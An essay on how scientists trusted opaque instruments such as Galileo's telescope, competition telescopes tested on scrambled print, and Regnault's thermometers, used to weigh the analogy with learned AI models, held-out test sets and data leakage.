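# Opaque scientific instruments before computers and the instrument analogy for AI

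## What it means for an instrument to be opaque

Scientists have often relied on instruments that they could not explain, and the telescope is the standard example. In late September 1608, Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle maker from Middelburg, demonstrated one in The Hague. Less than two years later, Galileo announced that he had used a telescope to find four moons circling Jupiter. Nobody yet had a theory of how its two lenses worked together. The astronomer Johannes Kepler gave the first in 1611, according to Antoni Malet's chapter in *The origins of the telescope*, edited by van Helden, Dupré and colleagues (2010). Kepler used an approximate rule for how glass bends light. The exact law of refraction was not printed until 1637, in a work by René Descartes, according to MacTutor's *Light through the ages*.

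Microscopes, thermometers and sealed laboratory devices have similar histories, which people now use as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. Most current AI systems are learned models: functions whose internal numbers come from fitting examples and not from a theory of the subject. Scientists use them to classify galaxies and predict the shapes of proteins, and usually nobody can explain how a given model arrives at its answers. A common response is that astronomers trusted the telescope before they understood it, so a well-tested model deserves the same trust. The strength of that response depends partly on what "understood" means, because there are several ways to fail to understand an instrument.

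### Opaque to whom, and when

Philosophers call this condition epistemic opacity. Writers on the subject still quote the definition from Humphreys (2008), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a time t if that person "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". An element is epistemically relevant if it bears on whether anyone should believe the result. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and even on the person. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader treats a step as an essential part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to keep.

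On this definition, opacity always depends on the user as well as the device. The English mathematician Thomas Harriot had found the law of refraction by 1601, and Willebrord Snell found it again in 1621, but neither published it. Kepler corresponded with Harriot, yet wrote his book on lenses without the law. San Diego State University's *Discovery of the Law of Refraction* identifies a treatise of 984 by Ibn Sahl as a possible precursor. By the summer of 1609 Harriot was also using a telescope he had made himself, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. Galileo was using much the same device in Italy that year, but didn't know the law. The telescope was somewhat less opaque to Harriot than to Galileo, but it was still opaque to both, because a law about a single glass surface falls some way short of a theory of the telescope.

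Under this definition, an instrument is opaque to anyone who is ignorant of even one relevant element. Almost every instrument is therefore opaque to almost everyone who uses it, so opacity alone cannot settle whether to trust a reading. Humphreys acknowledges this, noting that philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether a user must know what happens between input and output to know that the display represents something real.

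Humphreys reserves a stronger term, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements a person is by nature unable to know. His main case is computer simulations, which run through so many steps so quickly that no person or team could check the whole computation. He dates this situation to the 1940s. The telescope was never opaque in that way, because people were able to explain how it worked, and did so in stages over a few decades. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that accounts like Humphreys's focus too much on the limits of the person, and argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from those limits at all.

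Counting steps also misses how the telescope was opaque, since it had only two lenses. The philosopher Eric Winsberg's description of climate models fits better. He said that the people who build and use them do not always know which features account for their successes and failures, a point that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) takes up. The same can be true of a very simple device. An astronomer in 1610 could see every part of the telescope and still have no idea why one pair of lenses gave a sharp image and another pair a blur.

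### Three situations behind the phrase "black box"

People call an opaque instrument a black box when they know only what goes in and what comes out. The phrase covers three different situations, which Burrell (2016) distinguished in *How the machine thinks* for algorithms that filter spam and score credit. The same division works for instruments.

An instrument may be opaque because nobody knows how it works, as was true of the telescope before 1611. In Burrell's scheme, the corresponding kind of opacity comes from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run, and it affects the programmer as much as the customer.

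Far more often, only the maker knows how the instrument works. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy, a harsh term for something normal in laboratories. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher writing in the early twentieth century, observed that chemists and physiologists who use a thermometer or a galvanometer also take on the physicist's theories, as if they supposed the physicist infallible. A reading's value can depend on what the user knows. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, imagine a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may well conclude that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt. A developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful, and so has a much more reliable way of forming beliefs from the same display.

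Finally, an instrument's owner may keep its workings secret. The usual example is COMPAS, a program that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, report that its documentation indicates it is not too complicated to follow. Outsiders cannot inspect it, however, because it is proprietary. By contrast, the Dutch government refused Lipperhey a patent on the telescope because anyone who heard it described could build one. There was still no explanation of how it worked.

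These situations have different remedies. A disclosure order would let outsiders examine COMPAS, and a training course or a phone call to the manufacturer would help the chemist, but none of these would help with a device that nobody understands.

They also differ as precedents for trusting AI. When people trust cars or phones they do not understand, somebody else does understand those machines, and the users' trust depends on that person. A chemist's faith in a thermometer is therefore a poor precedent for faith in a system that no one can explain. The most relevant precedents are the cases in which the whole community lacked an explanation, and there are fewer of those.

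A user can be in more than one of these positions at once. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes learned models for reading medical images, which computer scientists build and validate and clinicians then adopt. The clinicians typically lack access to the full training data and have no systematic knowledge of where the model fails. The builders could in principle tell them about the data, but may understand what the finished model does with an image little better than the clinicians do.

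### Explaining an instrument, and fitting a model

To explain an instrument is to have a theory of how it turns what it is pointed at into a reading. A user can work out from this theory when the instrument will succeed and when it will fail. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) uses the example of the Geiger counter, which detects ionizing radiation. A tube holds an inert gas with an electric field across it. A particle passing through knocks an electron loose, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a charge large enough to register. Anyone who knows this also knows that the voltage must be high enough for the cascade to happen. They can also predict that a very strong source will produce a count that is too low, because the tube needs a moment to recover after each discharge. A user who didn't know how the counter works and had only tried it on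 weak sources would have no reason to suspect this.

A theory of an instrument is different from a theory of what the instrument is used to study. Optics explains how a telescope works, but not how many moons Jupiter has.

Duhem thought that physicists could not interpret a single instrument reading without a theory of the instrument. In his account, the physicist always has two pieces of apparatus in mind, the one of glass and metal on the bench and an abstract one that theory puts in its place. The strict version of this claim is hard to square with the early telescope, since observers reported moons and mountains well before they had a theory of its optics. A weaker version is more plausible, because those observers did assume, roughly, that the telescope enlarged what was in front of it and did not add spots of its own. This minimal assumption needed testing, but it was enough for them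 to interpret what they saw.

Makers of learned models start instead with a collection of examples, each an input paired with the correct output, such as a photograph of a galaxy and the type an astronomer assigned to it. They choose a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and give the weights arbitrary starting values. A computer runs the inputs through the function and measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. For each weight, it then calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower this error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The computer repeats these steps, often a very large number of times.

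Suppose a model has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. The only example has input 2 and correct output 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2w − 6) × 2, or −16, so raising w will reduce the error. If each adjustment subtracts a tenth of the slope from w, the first moves w to 2.6 and reduces the error to 0.64. The second moves w to 2.92 and reduces the error to about 0.03. After a few more, w is almost exactly 3.

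Once training ends, the makers run the model on a held-out test set, examples they kept back, to measure how often it is right.

If a model has a single weight of 3, anyone can see that it triples its input. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, arranged in layers that each feed the next. Every weight can be inspected, and anyone with enough patience could in principle do the calculation by hand. In that sense, as Duede says, the mathematics is fully transparent. But people generally cannot restate the calculation in terms of galaxies or proteins so that they can see what each part contributes and where the whole will go wrong. Researchers who try to interpret these networks often assume that training has produced some rule a person could grasp. Duede adds that there may be no such rule, a doubt that does not arise with the telescope.

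Philosophers disagree about how much theory goes into making a machine learning model. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that builders can mostly ignore the theory of the subject being modelled, although the finished model depends on it in a weak sense. Andrews (2025) replies in *The Immortal Science of ML* that every method of drawing conclusions from data, including machine learning, needs conceptual or theoretical resources to get started. Andrews is surely right that somebody has to choose the examples and decide what counts as a correct answer. But people can make those choices without being able to explain how the trained model gets from an input to an output, and a theory of the instrument would have to explain that.

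### The instrument analogy as an argument

The comparison between learned models and early instruments usually appears as a remark in passing. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists had good grounds for trusting some instruments that nobody could yet explain.
2. Those grounds consisted of certain checks on the readings, which scientists could make without an explanation.
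3. Scientists can make the same checks on learned models.
4. So scientists may trust a learned model that passes the checks on the same grounds, even if nobody can explain it.

Mitchell (2019) argues in *Instrumental Perspectivism* that the norms for judging other instruments should also govern AI, but Duede denies that the justification carries over.

The second premise has considerable support in the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists the ways in which experimenters come to trust an apparatus. They check whether a new spectrometer reproduces the known lines of hydrogen. If they had to mix a sample with oil, they check that the oil's spectrum appears too. They rule out other explanations of the result, and they look for the same result with a different kind of apparatus. These checks do not require a theory of the device,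 and the entry is clear that they do not guarantee a correct result. But the list also includes using an apparatus that rests on a well-supported theory, and Mitchell too counts theory among the reasons for trusting an instrument. Defending the second premise therefore requires showing that the other checks were enough when such a theory was missing.

The third premise requires that passing a test be as strong evidence about a model as it was about the instrument, not just that someone can carry out the same procedure on both. A lens that enlarges a church tower faithfully will bend the light from a ship in the same way, because it is the same glass. If a model classifies a thousand test images correctly, there is good reason to expect it to succeed on a new image that resembles them, but much less reason if the new image does not.

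Someone judging an unfamiliar instrument would probably first point it at things they could verify without it, as Galileo's contemporaries did with the telescope. This check bears on the first premise, which is a claim about history, and on the third, because a held-out test set is the closest equivalent in machine learning. Comparing instruments with each other when no standard exists also tests the third premise, as does separating what is really there from what the instrument added. For each check, the question is whether the version for learned models accomplishes the same thing. Sealed devices that users never open cast doubt on the first premise again, because users' trust in them may have depended on the maker's knowledge all along.

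The second premise depends on what a theory of an instrument adds once it exists. If Kepler's account of lenses, or Ernst Abbe's later account of the microscope, gave users something that no check had given them, then people have a reason to trust a mature instrument that they lack for an unexplained model. The analogy would then justify only the more tentative trust that people had in the telescope in 1610. The third premise applies to current work in black hole imaging, where astronomers are considering learned models alongside older algorithms that can check them. The phrase "on the same grounds" in the conclusion raises a separate difficulty. A thermometer gives its reading because the thing it touches heats the mercury. A model's output has no such direct physical link to the world, so it is an open question whether a learned model is an instrument at all.

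## Testing an instrument on things that can be checked without it

The first people to try a telescope pointed it at things they could check some other way. Albert van Helden's chapter in van Helden and colleagues recounts that Count Maurits, the commander of the Dutch army, looked through Lipperhey's instrument at the end of September 1608 and viewed the church clock in Delft, a few miles from The Hague. Anyone could check what he saw by going to Delft and looking at the clock. In August 1609 Galileo, then professor of mathematics at Padua, presented the Venetian Senate with a telescope that magnified about eight times. He wrote afterwards that senators had climbed the city's bell towers and picked out ships two hours or more before they were visible to the naked eye. Ships make a good test because the observer has to say what is there before the ships are close enough for anyone to check.

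Galileo also gave his readers a way to test their telescopes. In *Sidereus Nuncius*, the Latin book of March 1610 that announced Jupiter's moons, he warned that a telescope had to magnify at least twenty times to show everything he had seen. His instructions for checking the magnification are in *The Sidereal Messenger*, the 1880 English translation. The reader cuts out two paper squares, one with sides twenty times as long as the other's, and fixes both to the same wall. Standing well back with both eyes open, the reader looks at the small square through the telescope with one eye and at the large square with the other. If the two look the same size, the telescope magnifies twenty times.

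The test with paper squares measures only magnification. In *Replication or Monopoly?*, the historian Biagioli quotes a letter of August 1610 in which Kepler complained that the only twenty-power telescope he had gave a dim and poorly resolved image. That telescope would have passed the test, but Kepler still had not seen Jupiter's moons.

Telescope makers judged image quality by trial. Galileo ground between 60 and 100 objectives, the large lenses at the front of the tube, over perhaps eight months, and by van Helden's account only a handful were good enough to show what he had discovered. Giuseppe Molesini, writing in the same volume, thinks the most obvious test of a new objective was to mount it and look at a bright star or planet. Molesini and his colleagues measured a broken objective of Galileo's that survives in Florence and found it almost optically perfect for use by eye. So a patient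 maker could pick out excellent lenses without a theory of the telescope.

### Good on Earth, bad in the sky

In April 1610 Galileo spent two nights observing in Bologna with a group that included Giovanni Magini, the university's professor of mathematics, and Magini's assistant, Martin Horky. On 27 April Horky wrote to Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on Earth but badly in the sky, where fixed stars appeared double. Magini told Kepler that nobody present had seen Jupiter's moons perfectly. Both men suspected an optical illusion, according to *Martin Horky*, a biographical note from IMSS, the history of science museum in Florence. Horky published a book against Galileo later that year.

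In his complaint, Horky accepted that the telescope shows towers and ships as they are, but denied that it must therefore show the sky as it is. That inference comes naturally to anyone who has tried a telescope on a church tower.

Biagioli thinks Horky was probably right that the stars looked double, and lists coloured fringes, a narrow field of view, and blurring towards the edge as other faults of early telescopes. A tower in daylight is large and evenly lit, so a slight doubling of its outline is easy to miss. A star is a bright point on a black background, so the same fault makes it look like two stars. A telescope that worked well on towers would therefore not necessarily work well on stars.

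The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made a more general version of the argument in *Against Method* (1975). Someone looking at a distant church through a telescope already knows roughly what churches look like, and can use that knowledge and the surroundings to discount distortions from the lenses. Nobody in 1610 knew what Jupiter looked like from close up. Most philosophers also believed that the heavens were made of a different substance from the Earth, so they had no particular reason to expect starlight to behave in a tube as lamplight did. Feyerabend argued that Galileo needed extra assumptions and some propaganda to persuade people with his evidence, which became unproblematic only after they had learned to interpret it in a new way.

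This is logically right, since someone who knew nothing about the telescope except that it worked on towers was not entitled to believe in moons of Jupiter. It is less convincing as history. Biagioli points out that astronomers commonly accepted Galileo's claims within nine months, and that Jupiter was too close to the Sun to observe for about two of those months. The Jesuit astronomers in Rome who accepted the claims were not Copernicans, so they did not already want the Earth to be one planet among several.

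Horky saw the same spots near Jupiter that Galileo saw, but disagreed about what they were. In his book he reported two tiny spots on 24 April and four on 25 April, and Galileo's private log has the same configurations for those nights. This is a problem for the view that observers with different beliefs saw different things.

### Why the spots had to be moons

The best reply to Horky came from watching Jupiter for longer than two nights. Galileo's record in *Sidereus Nuncius* begins on 7 January 1610, with three small stars in a line with Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west. He took them for ordinary fixed stars. On 8 January all three were to the west, and he wondered whether Jupiter had moved east past them, contrary to the astronomical tables. The 9th was cloudy. On the 10th he saw only two stars, both to the east, and realised that Jupiter's motion could not account for the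 change. By the 11th he had concluded that the stars were circling the planet, and on the 13th he saw a fourth. He kept observing until 2 March and printed more than sixty of the configurations he saw.

Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, argued in May 1611 that if the telescope produced the spots beside Jupiter, it should produce them in the same places whenever it was aimed at the planet in the same way. But they appeared in different places on different evenings. A flawed lens should also produce spots beside other planets, such as Mars. Galileo made a similar point that month when he jokingly promised 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed satellites around one planet and not around others.

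This argument uses what happens in the sky itself, so no one has to assume that a telescope good enough for towers is good enough for planets. It still assumes that the telescope stays the same from night to night, but an observer can check that on a tower the next morning.

Even so, people could watch the moons move and reject the conclusion. In a letter of 19 August 1610, which Famous Trials gives in translation, Galileo told Kepler about a man in Venice who had observed the satellites several times. The man was certain they were not planets because they always stayed with Jupiter, sometimes ahead of it and sometimes behind, as moons do.

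The mountains on the Moon were harder to defend, and critics accused Galileo of assuming that the Moon was like the Earth in order to show that it was. He had noticed that the line between the bright and dark parts of the Moon was jagged. Bright points also appeared inside the dark part, grew for two or three hours, and then joined the bright part. The rising Sun lights mountain peaks on Earth in the same way, so Galileo concluded that the Moon had mountains too. In 1612 Giulio Cesare La Galla, who taught philosophy in Rome, objected that similar appearances point to similar causes only if the two bodies are of a similar kind, and Aristotelians denied that the Earth and the Moon were.

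Biagioli notes that the Moon's spots changed with the angle of the sunlight, and that Galileo printed the half Moon from both halves of the month to show the pattern of light and shadow reversing. A defect in a lens would not change with the sunlight in this way. But La Galla agreed that the telescope was reliable and that the Moon looked rough through it. He disputed the explanation for that appearance, so no number of trials of the telescope on towers would have changed his mind.

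The reasoning is also less circular than he suggested. Galileo needed to assume that a solid bump lit from the side casts a shadow on the Moon as it does on the Earth, but not that the Moon was made of rock or had any bumps. Some opponents still avoided the conclusion. Lodovico delle Colombe, for example, suggested that clear crystal filled the valleys, so that the Moon was a perfect sphere after all. Galileo answered that he could just as well imagine invisible crystal mountains on top.

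### Who managed to check, and what Galileo kept back

Very few people confirmed Jupiter's moons in 1610, and Biagioli finds that none of them had Galileo's direct help. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no background in astronomy, built his own telescope and saw them in May. Kepler observed them from 30 August to 9 September with a telescope Galileo had made for the Elector of Cologne. Kepler had each observer draw in chalk what he saw, out of sight of the others, before they compared drawings. Harriot saw the moons in England in October, and two observers in France saw them in November.

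The confirmation that counted most came from the Jesuit college in Rome, whose senior mathematician, Christoph Clavius, was known across Europe. *„Nyní jsem hvězdným poslem já“* (Ledvoňová, 2016), a Czech study of the Roman Jesuits, describes how their first home-made telescope failed to show Jupiter's moons. According to a letter of 1 October, Clavius joked that someone would first have to build a telescope that made the moons and then showed them, though one historian doubts he ever said this. Galileo had already told Clavius that the failure did not surprise him, because the observation needed an excellent telescope on a steady mount.

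The joke was fair, whoever made it. If a telescope counts as good only when it shows the moons, any failure to see them can be blamed on the telescope, and no observation can count as evidence against them. The Jesuits got around this problem by building a better telescope, obtaining another from Santini, and looking for longer. They saw the moons on several nights from 22 November. Clavius was still unsure whether they were planets after the first few sightings, and it took about two weeks of daily observation to persuade the group. He confirmed the discovery in a letter to Galileo on 17 December. Mark Welser, a learned correspondent who had refused to believe in the moons, changed his mind largely on Clavius's word. Many others probably did the same, so belief in the moons spread across Europe mostly through trust in a few people who had checked.

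Galileo could have made the checking much easier. *Sidereus Nuncius* does not explain how to grind a suitable lens or give any dimensions or focal lengths. It also leaves out the cardboard-like ring, or diaphragm, that covered the irregular edge of the objective and sharpened the image. Galileo explained the ring to a Florentine courtier in January 1610, but Clavius had to ask about it almost a year later. Galileo sent telescopes to princes and cardinals. When Kepler begged for one, Galileo replied that his best was in the Grand Duke's collection and that he had taken his lens-grinding machine apart to move house.

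In Biagioli's view, Galileo worried that others would see the moons too quickly and make the next discovery before he did, not that they would fail to see them. This explains why he published so many positions of the moons and so little about the telescope, because the positions supported his claim without equipping a rival. The strategy worked, but it left most readers unable to tell whether a failure to see the moons meant that the claim was false or that their telescope was bad.

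### Reading nonsense across a dark room

A printed page is a better test of a telescope than a moon whose existence is disputed. By the 1660s, Roman telescope makers were using print in public contests. Eustachio Divini was the acknowledged master of the trade, and Giuseppe Campani, who was 25 years younger and known mainly as a clockmaker, needed to beat him to establish a reputation. Observers looked at the same sheet of text through each man's telescope and compared how much they could read.

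In 1664 the Accademia del Cimento, a Medici-sponsored scientific society in Florence, took over the design of these trials. *Divini and Campani* (Righini Bonelli and Van Helden, 1981) includes the society's papers on the subject. The catalogue entry for the Royal Society's *An account off some of Signor Campani his new optick glasses*, an English translation of a contemporary account, describes the procedure. Lorenzo Magalotti, the society's secretary, sent instructions to Paolo Falconieri, a Medici courtier, who was to run the test in Rome. Observers had to read two printed sheets through the telescope from a distance, in a darkened room with two lights. The sheets had eleven lines, each in smaller type than the one before. In December 1664, observers tested three of Campani's telescopes and five of Divini's at the Panfilio palace on the Piazza Navona.

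The designers worried most that observers would guess the text. Someone who could make out only "Nel mezzo del cam" could finish the famous line from memory, so one sheet carried meaningless words. The catalogue entry describes these as random letters, while IMSS's *Telescope competition* describes them as phrases from Dante, Petrarch and Ariosto in scrambled order. Nobody showed the observers the text beforehand.

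The second sheet was even stricter. It had single letters, all without the upstrokes and tails that make an *l* or a *p* recognisable from its outline. The printers also flattened the paper, because shadows in the grooves left by the type might have helped or misled a reader. About a dozen letters have no upstrokes or tails. Someone guessing at random among them would get five in a row right about once in 250,000 attempts (12 multiplied by itself five times), so five correct readings in a row would almost certainly have come from seeing the letters through the glass.

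But two problems made the trial's results inconclusive. Campani's brother Matteo recorded the lengths of telescopes as shorter than they were. Longer telescopes of the period could usually magnify more, so one that made small type legible at a modest length was better made. The telescopes he recorded as shorter were probably his brother's, in which case the false lengths made them look better than they were. Divini also changed the lighting by adding a candle.

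Even so, Campani seems to have had the better telescopes. IMSS concludes that there was no official winner but that his instruments proved more precise. *Perpetual Quest*, a chapter on his career, claims that he came out best in every contest of the series, which is hard to reconcile with an inconclusive trial. The sheets were also an advance. Righini Bonelli and Van Helden compare the best of them to the charts that eye doctors standardised two centuries later.

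### The held-out test set

The held-out test set is the closest equivalent to Falconieri's sheets for a learned model. Suppose astronomers have agreed on the types of 3,300 galaxies. They set aside the photographs of 300, picked at random, train a model on the rest, and then run it once on the 300. As with the Delft clock, the test requires only correct answers from another source. If the astronomers have mislabelled a galaxy, the model is marked correct for making the same mistake.

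Suppose the model makes no errors on the 300 cases. It could still make errors on other cases, but a short calculation gives a limit on its error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting one randomly chosen case right is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting all 300 right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 2%, that is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so a model that bad would almost never get all 300 right. For an error rate of 1%, it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%.

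If a model makes no mistakes on 300 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. A model with an error rate above about 1% would have less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes. When there are none, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases. One mistake in 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

No user of an early telescope had anything like this. Maurits checked his by looking at one clock, and nobody could have quantified how often the telescope would mislead him. In this respect, the check on a learned model is much stronger.

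But the calculation holds only if the 300 cases are independent, so ten photographs each of thirty galaxies would not qualify. Future cases must also come from the same source in the same proportions. If the observatory installs a new camera, the bound no longer applies, and the mathematics does not provide a new one.

A test can miss failures on rare cases even when nothing changes. Suppose one galaxy in 200 belongs to an unusual type, and the model gets every one of them wrong. Its overall error rate could still be 0.5%, which is within the bound. A random test set of 300 galaxies has a 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, chance of containing none of the unusual type, in which case the model could get a perfect score. Such a model may be acceptable for counting common types, but it would be useless for finding the unusual ones, and finding unusual things is a large part of what scientists want instruments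 for.

Galileo's telescope was in a similar position when he turned it from ships to Jupiter. The move was risky even for a simple instrument, as Horky found when he saw single stars doubled through it. The case for Jupiter's moons rested on the regular motion of the spots of light, which observers could check in the sky, where the telescope had no track record. Someone who uses a model on a new kind of case also has to find a new check there. A test set cannot provide one, and the model's earlier score is at most a reason to think the effort worthwhile.

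### When the answers get into the training data

A model can also do well on a test because information about the test cases was available during its training, which is called data leakage. The most obvious kind is a test case that also appears in the training data. Often the overlap is less obvious, as when one scan of a patient is in the training data and another scan of the same patient is in the test data. Researchers can also leak information by using the whole dataset to fill in missing values before they divide it into training and test data.

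In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also examined published work on predicting civil wars, which had reported that complex models did much better than older statistical methods. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, that advantage almost disappeared.

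The problem has persisted since that survey. In 2025 Graber and colleagues published *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, a study of models that predict how tightly a potential drug will bind to a protein. Researchers commonly trained these models on one public database and tested them on a separate benchmark, but nearly half of the benchmark cases had a close match in the training data. A simple program that averaged the answers from the five most similar training examples was competitive with some published models. When Graber and colleagues removed the matches and retrained leading models, their scores fell substantially.

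The scrambled words in Rome guarded against the same kind of mistake. A model trained on a near-copy of a test case can give the right answer without working it out, just as a reader who knows Dante can without seeing the page. Keeping the text secret corresponds to keeping the test set hidden. Graber and colleagues also removed the protein from their own model's input, which is close to covering the page. The model's predictions then failed, as they should if it had been using the protein.

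The comparison breaks down because a learned model also contains the kind of prior knowledge that, in the contest, only the reader had. The organisers could scramble Dante's words without removing anything the telescope needed. But a model's ability to deal with a new protein comes from what it has learned from other proteins, so a test made of pure nonsense would remove the regularities it uses. Unlike the telescope's testers, a model's testers have to decide how similar a test case can be to the training data and still be a test, and the right answer depends on how different the real cases will be from that data.

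Keeping the answers secret also does little to stop people who control the rest of the trial, as Matteo Campani and Divini demonstrated. The common version of this problem in machine learning is trying many models on the same test set and reporting the best. Suppose a team tests 100 models on 300 cases, and each model is wrong 2% of the time. Any one model has about a 0.2% chance of getting every case right, but if their mistakes are independent, there is about a one in five chance that at least one will. The team could then report a 95% upper bound of 1% for a model whose real error rate is 2%. Galileo also kept the few lenses that performed best out of perhaps a hundred, but he could test them again on the next clear night. A team likewise needs to retest its best model on cases it has not used before.

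## Comparing instruments with one another when there is no standard

An instrument cannot be checked against known answers when there is no other way to get those answers. Thermometer makers had this problem from the start. A person can feel that one bath is hotter than another, but not that it is 20 degrees hotter, and only other thermometers gave a number.

Thermometer makers first needed temperatures that stayed the same, so that they could mark them on every instrument. Even the boiling point of water turned out to be unreliable. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the matter in 1776, the best thermometers disagreed about it by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026). Air pressure caused some of the variation, but the way the water boiled seemed to matter too. Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from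 Geneva, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and could then heat the water to 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Steam proved a steadier standard than the water, provided the maker also fixed the pressure.

### Why nobody could show that mercury expands evenly

Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree between them. Suppose a maker marks the freezing and boiling points of water as 0 and 100 on a mercury, an alcohol and a water thermometer, and divides each scale into equal parts. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. These figures appear in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name.

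Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws"). Nobody can observe temperature directly, so a thermometer user observes the volume of a liquid and infers the temperature from it. The inference depends on a law that connects the two, such as "mercury expands by the same amount for every degree". Testing that law would mean measuring the mercury's volume at a series of known temperatures, and nobody could know those temperatures without already having a thermometer they could trust.

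De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should produce a mixture halfway between them, at 40 degrees on his 80-degree scale. At that temperature, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer only 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

De Luc's method of mixtures assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. In 1803 René-Just Haüy held a theory of heat that implied the true temperature of a mixture was lower than De Luc calculated. In 1808 John Dalton argued that it was higher. An experiment to settle this would have had to measure how much heat water takes up at each temperature, which again requires a thermometer.

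### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault required thermometers of the same type to agree with each other under the same conditions, a criterion known as comparability. He did not try to prove that any thermometer gave the true temperature. He had to assume that a body has only one temperature at a time, but otherwise needed almost no theory of heat.

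Mercury thermometers failed the test because the glass expands along with the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made of several kinds of glass, all marked to agree at 0°C and 100°C. The table, from the NYU notes, gives readings in degrees Celsius for two of them and for an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of trapped air.

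| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

At the top of the range, the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees, so Regnault could conclude, without knowing the true temperature, that at least one of them was wrong.

Regnault then compared air thermometers that held air at different densities. In one pair, the air at 0°C was at roughly normal atmospheric pressure in the first thermometer and about three quarters of that in the second. Up to 340°C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

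Regnault's air thermometer had a mercury thermometer inside it, which measured the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes. Chang defends this use of an instrument that Regnault had just discredited. The tubes held very little air, at temperatures where mercury and air thermometers hardly disagreed, so any resulting error in the final reading was small. The test also compared only the final readings, so Regnault didn't have to justify every step that led to them.

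Comparability cannot show that an instrument is right. If every clock from one factory gains ten minutes a day, the clocks will agree with one another and all be wrong. Similarly, Regnault's results were compatible with air expanding unevenly, as long as it did so in the same way at every density he tried. He also did not test the thermometers much above 340°C.

The test may also fail to single out one type of instrument. When Regnault filled a thermometer with a gas other than air, it read nearly three degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C. If thermometers using that gas had agreed with one another as well as the air thermometers did, the test would have given him no way to choose between the two types.

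Makers could have made mercury thermometers agree much better by all using the same glass, but the thermometers would not have become more accurate. Regnault's result was impressive because he changed something that might have affected the readings and found that it hardly did. Granados Mateo points out that there is always something else to vary, so experimenters have to judge when to stop.

The air thermometer turned out to be a good choice. Later in the century, William Thomson used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Experiments by Thomson and James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale in practice, according to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*. Until then, people who used Regnault's thermometers had good reason to prefer air to mercury, but less reason to think that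 the air thermometer's readings were true.

### Seeing the same thing by different means

Agreement between instruments of different types, called convergence, can provide stronger evidence because the instruments are less likely to share a source of error. The French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage when its two ends are at different temperatures. None was beyond doubt at such low temperatures, but they all gave about −40°C.

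Ian Hacking made the best-known philosophical case for convergence in *Microscopes*, a chapter published in 1983. His main example came from a laboratory where he had worked. An electron microscope showed small dark dots in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Biologists called them dense bodies, which meant only that they blocked electrons. The dots might have been part of the platelet or artefacts produced by the microscope.

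Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. He photographed them with an electron microscope and picked out slices with distinctive patterns of dots. He then stained those slices with a fluorescent dye and photographed them with a fluorescence microscope, which detects the light that the dye gives off. He used the letters to find the same piece of the same platelet in both photographs. Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but within five minutes he knew he was wrong, because they were in the same places in both sets of pictures.

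Electrons passing through a platelet and a dye giving off light have almost nothing in common physically. Hacking argued that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both processes produced the same false pattern time after time. Suppose two photographs are each divided into the same 100 small areas, and five areas in each contain dots. There are about 75 million ways to choose five areas out of 100, so if the dots in one photograph had nothing to do with those in the other, the chance of an exact match would be about one in 75 million.

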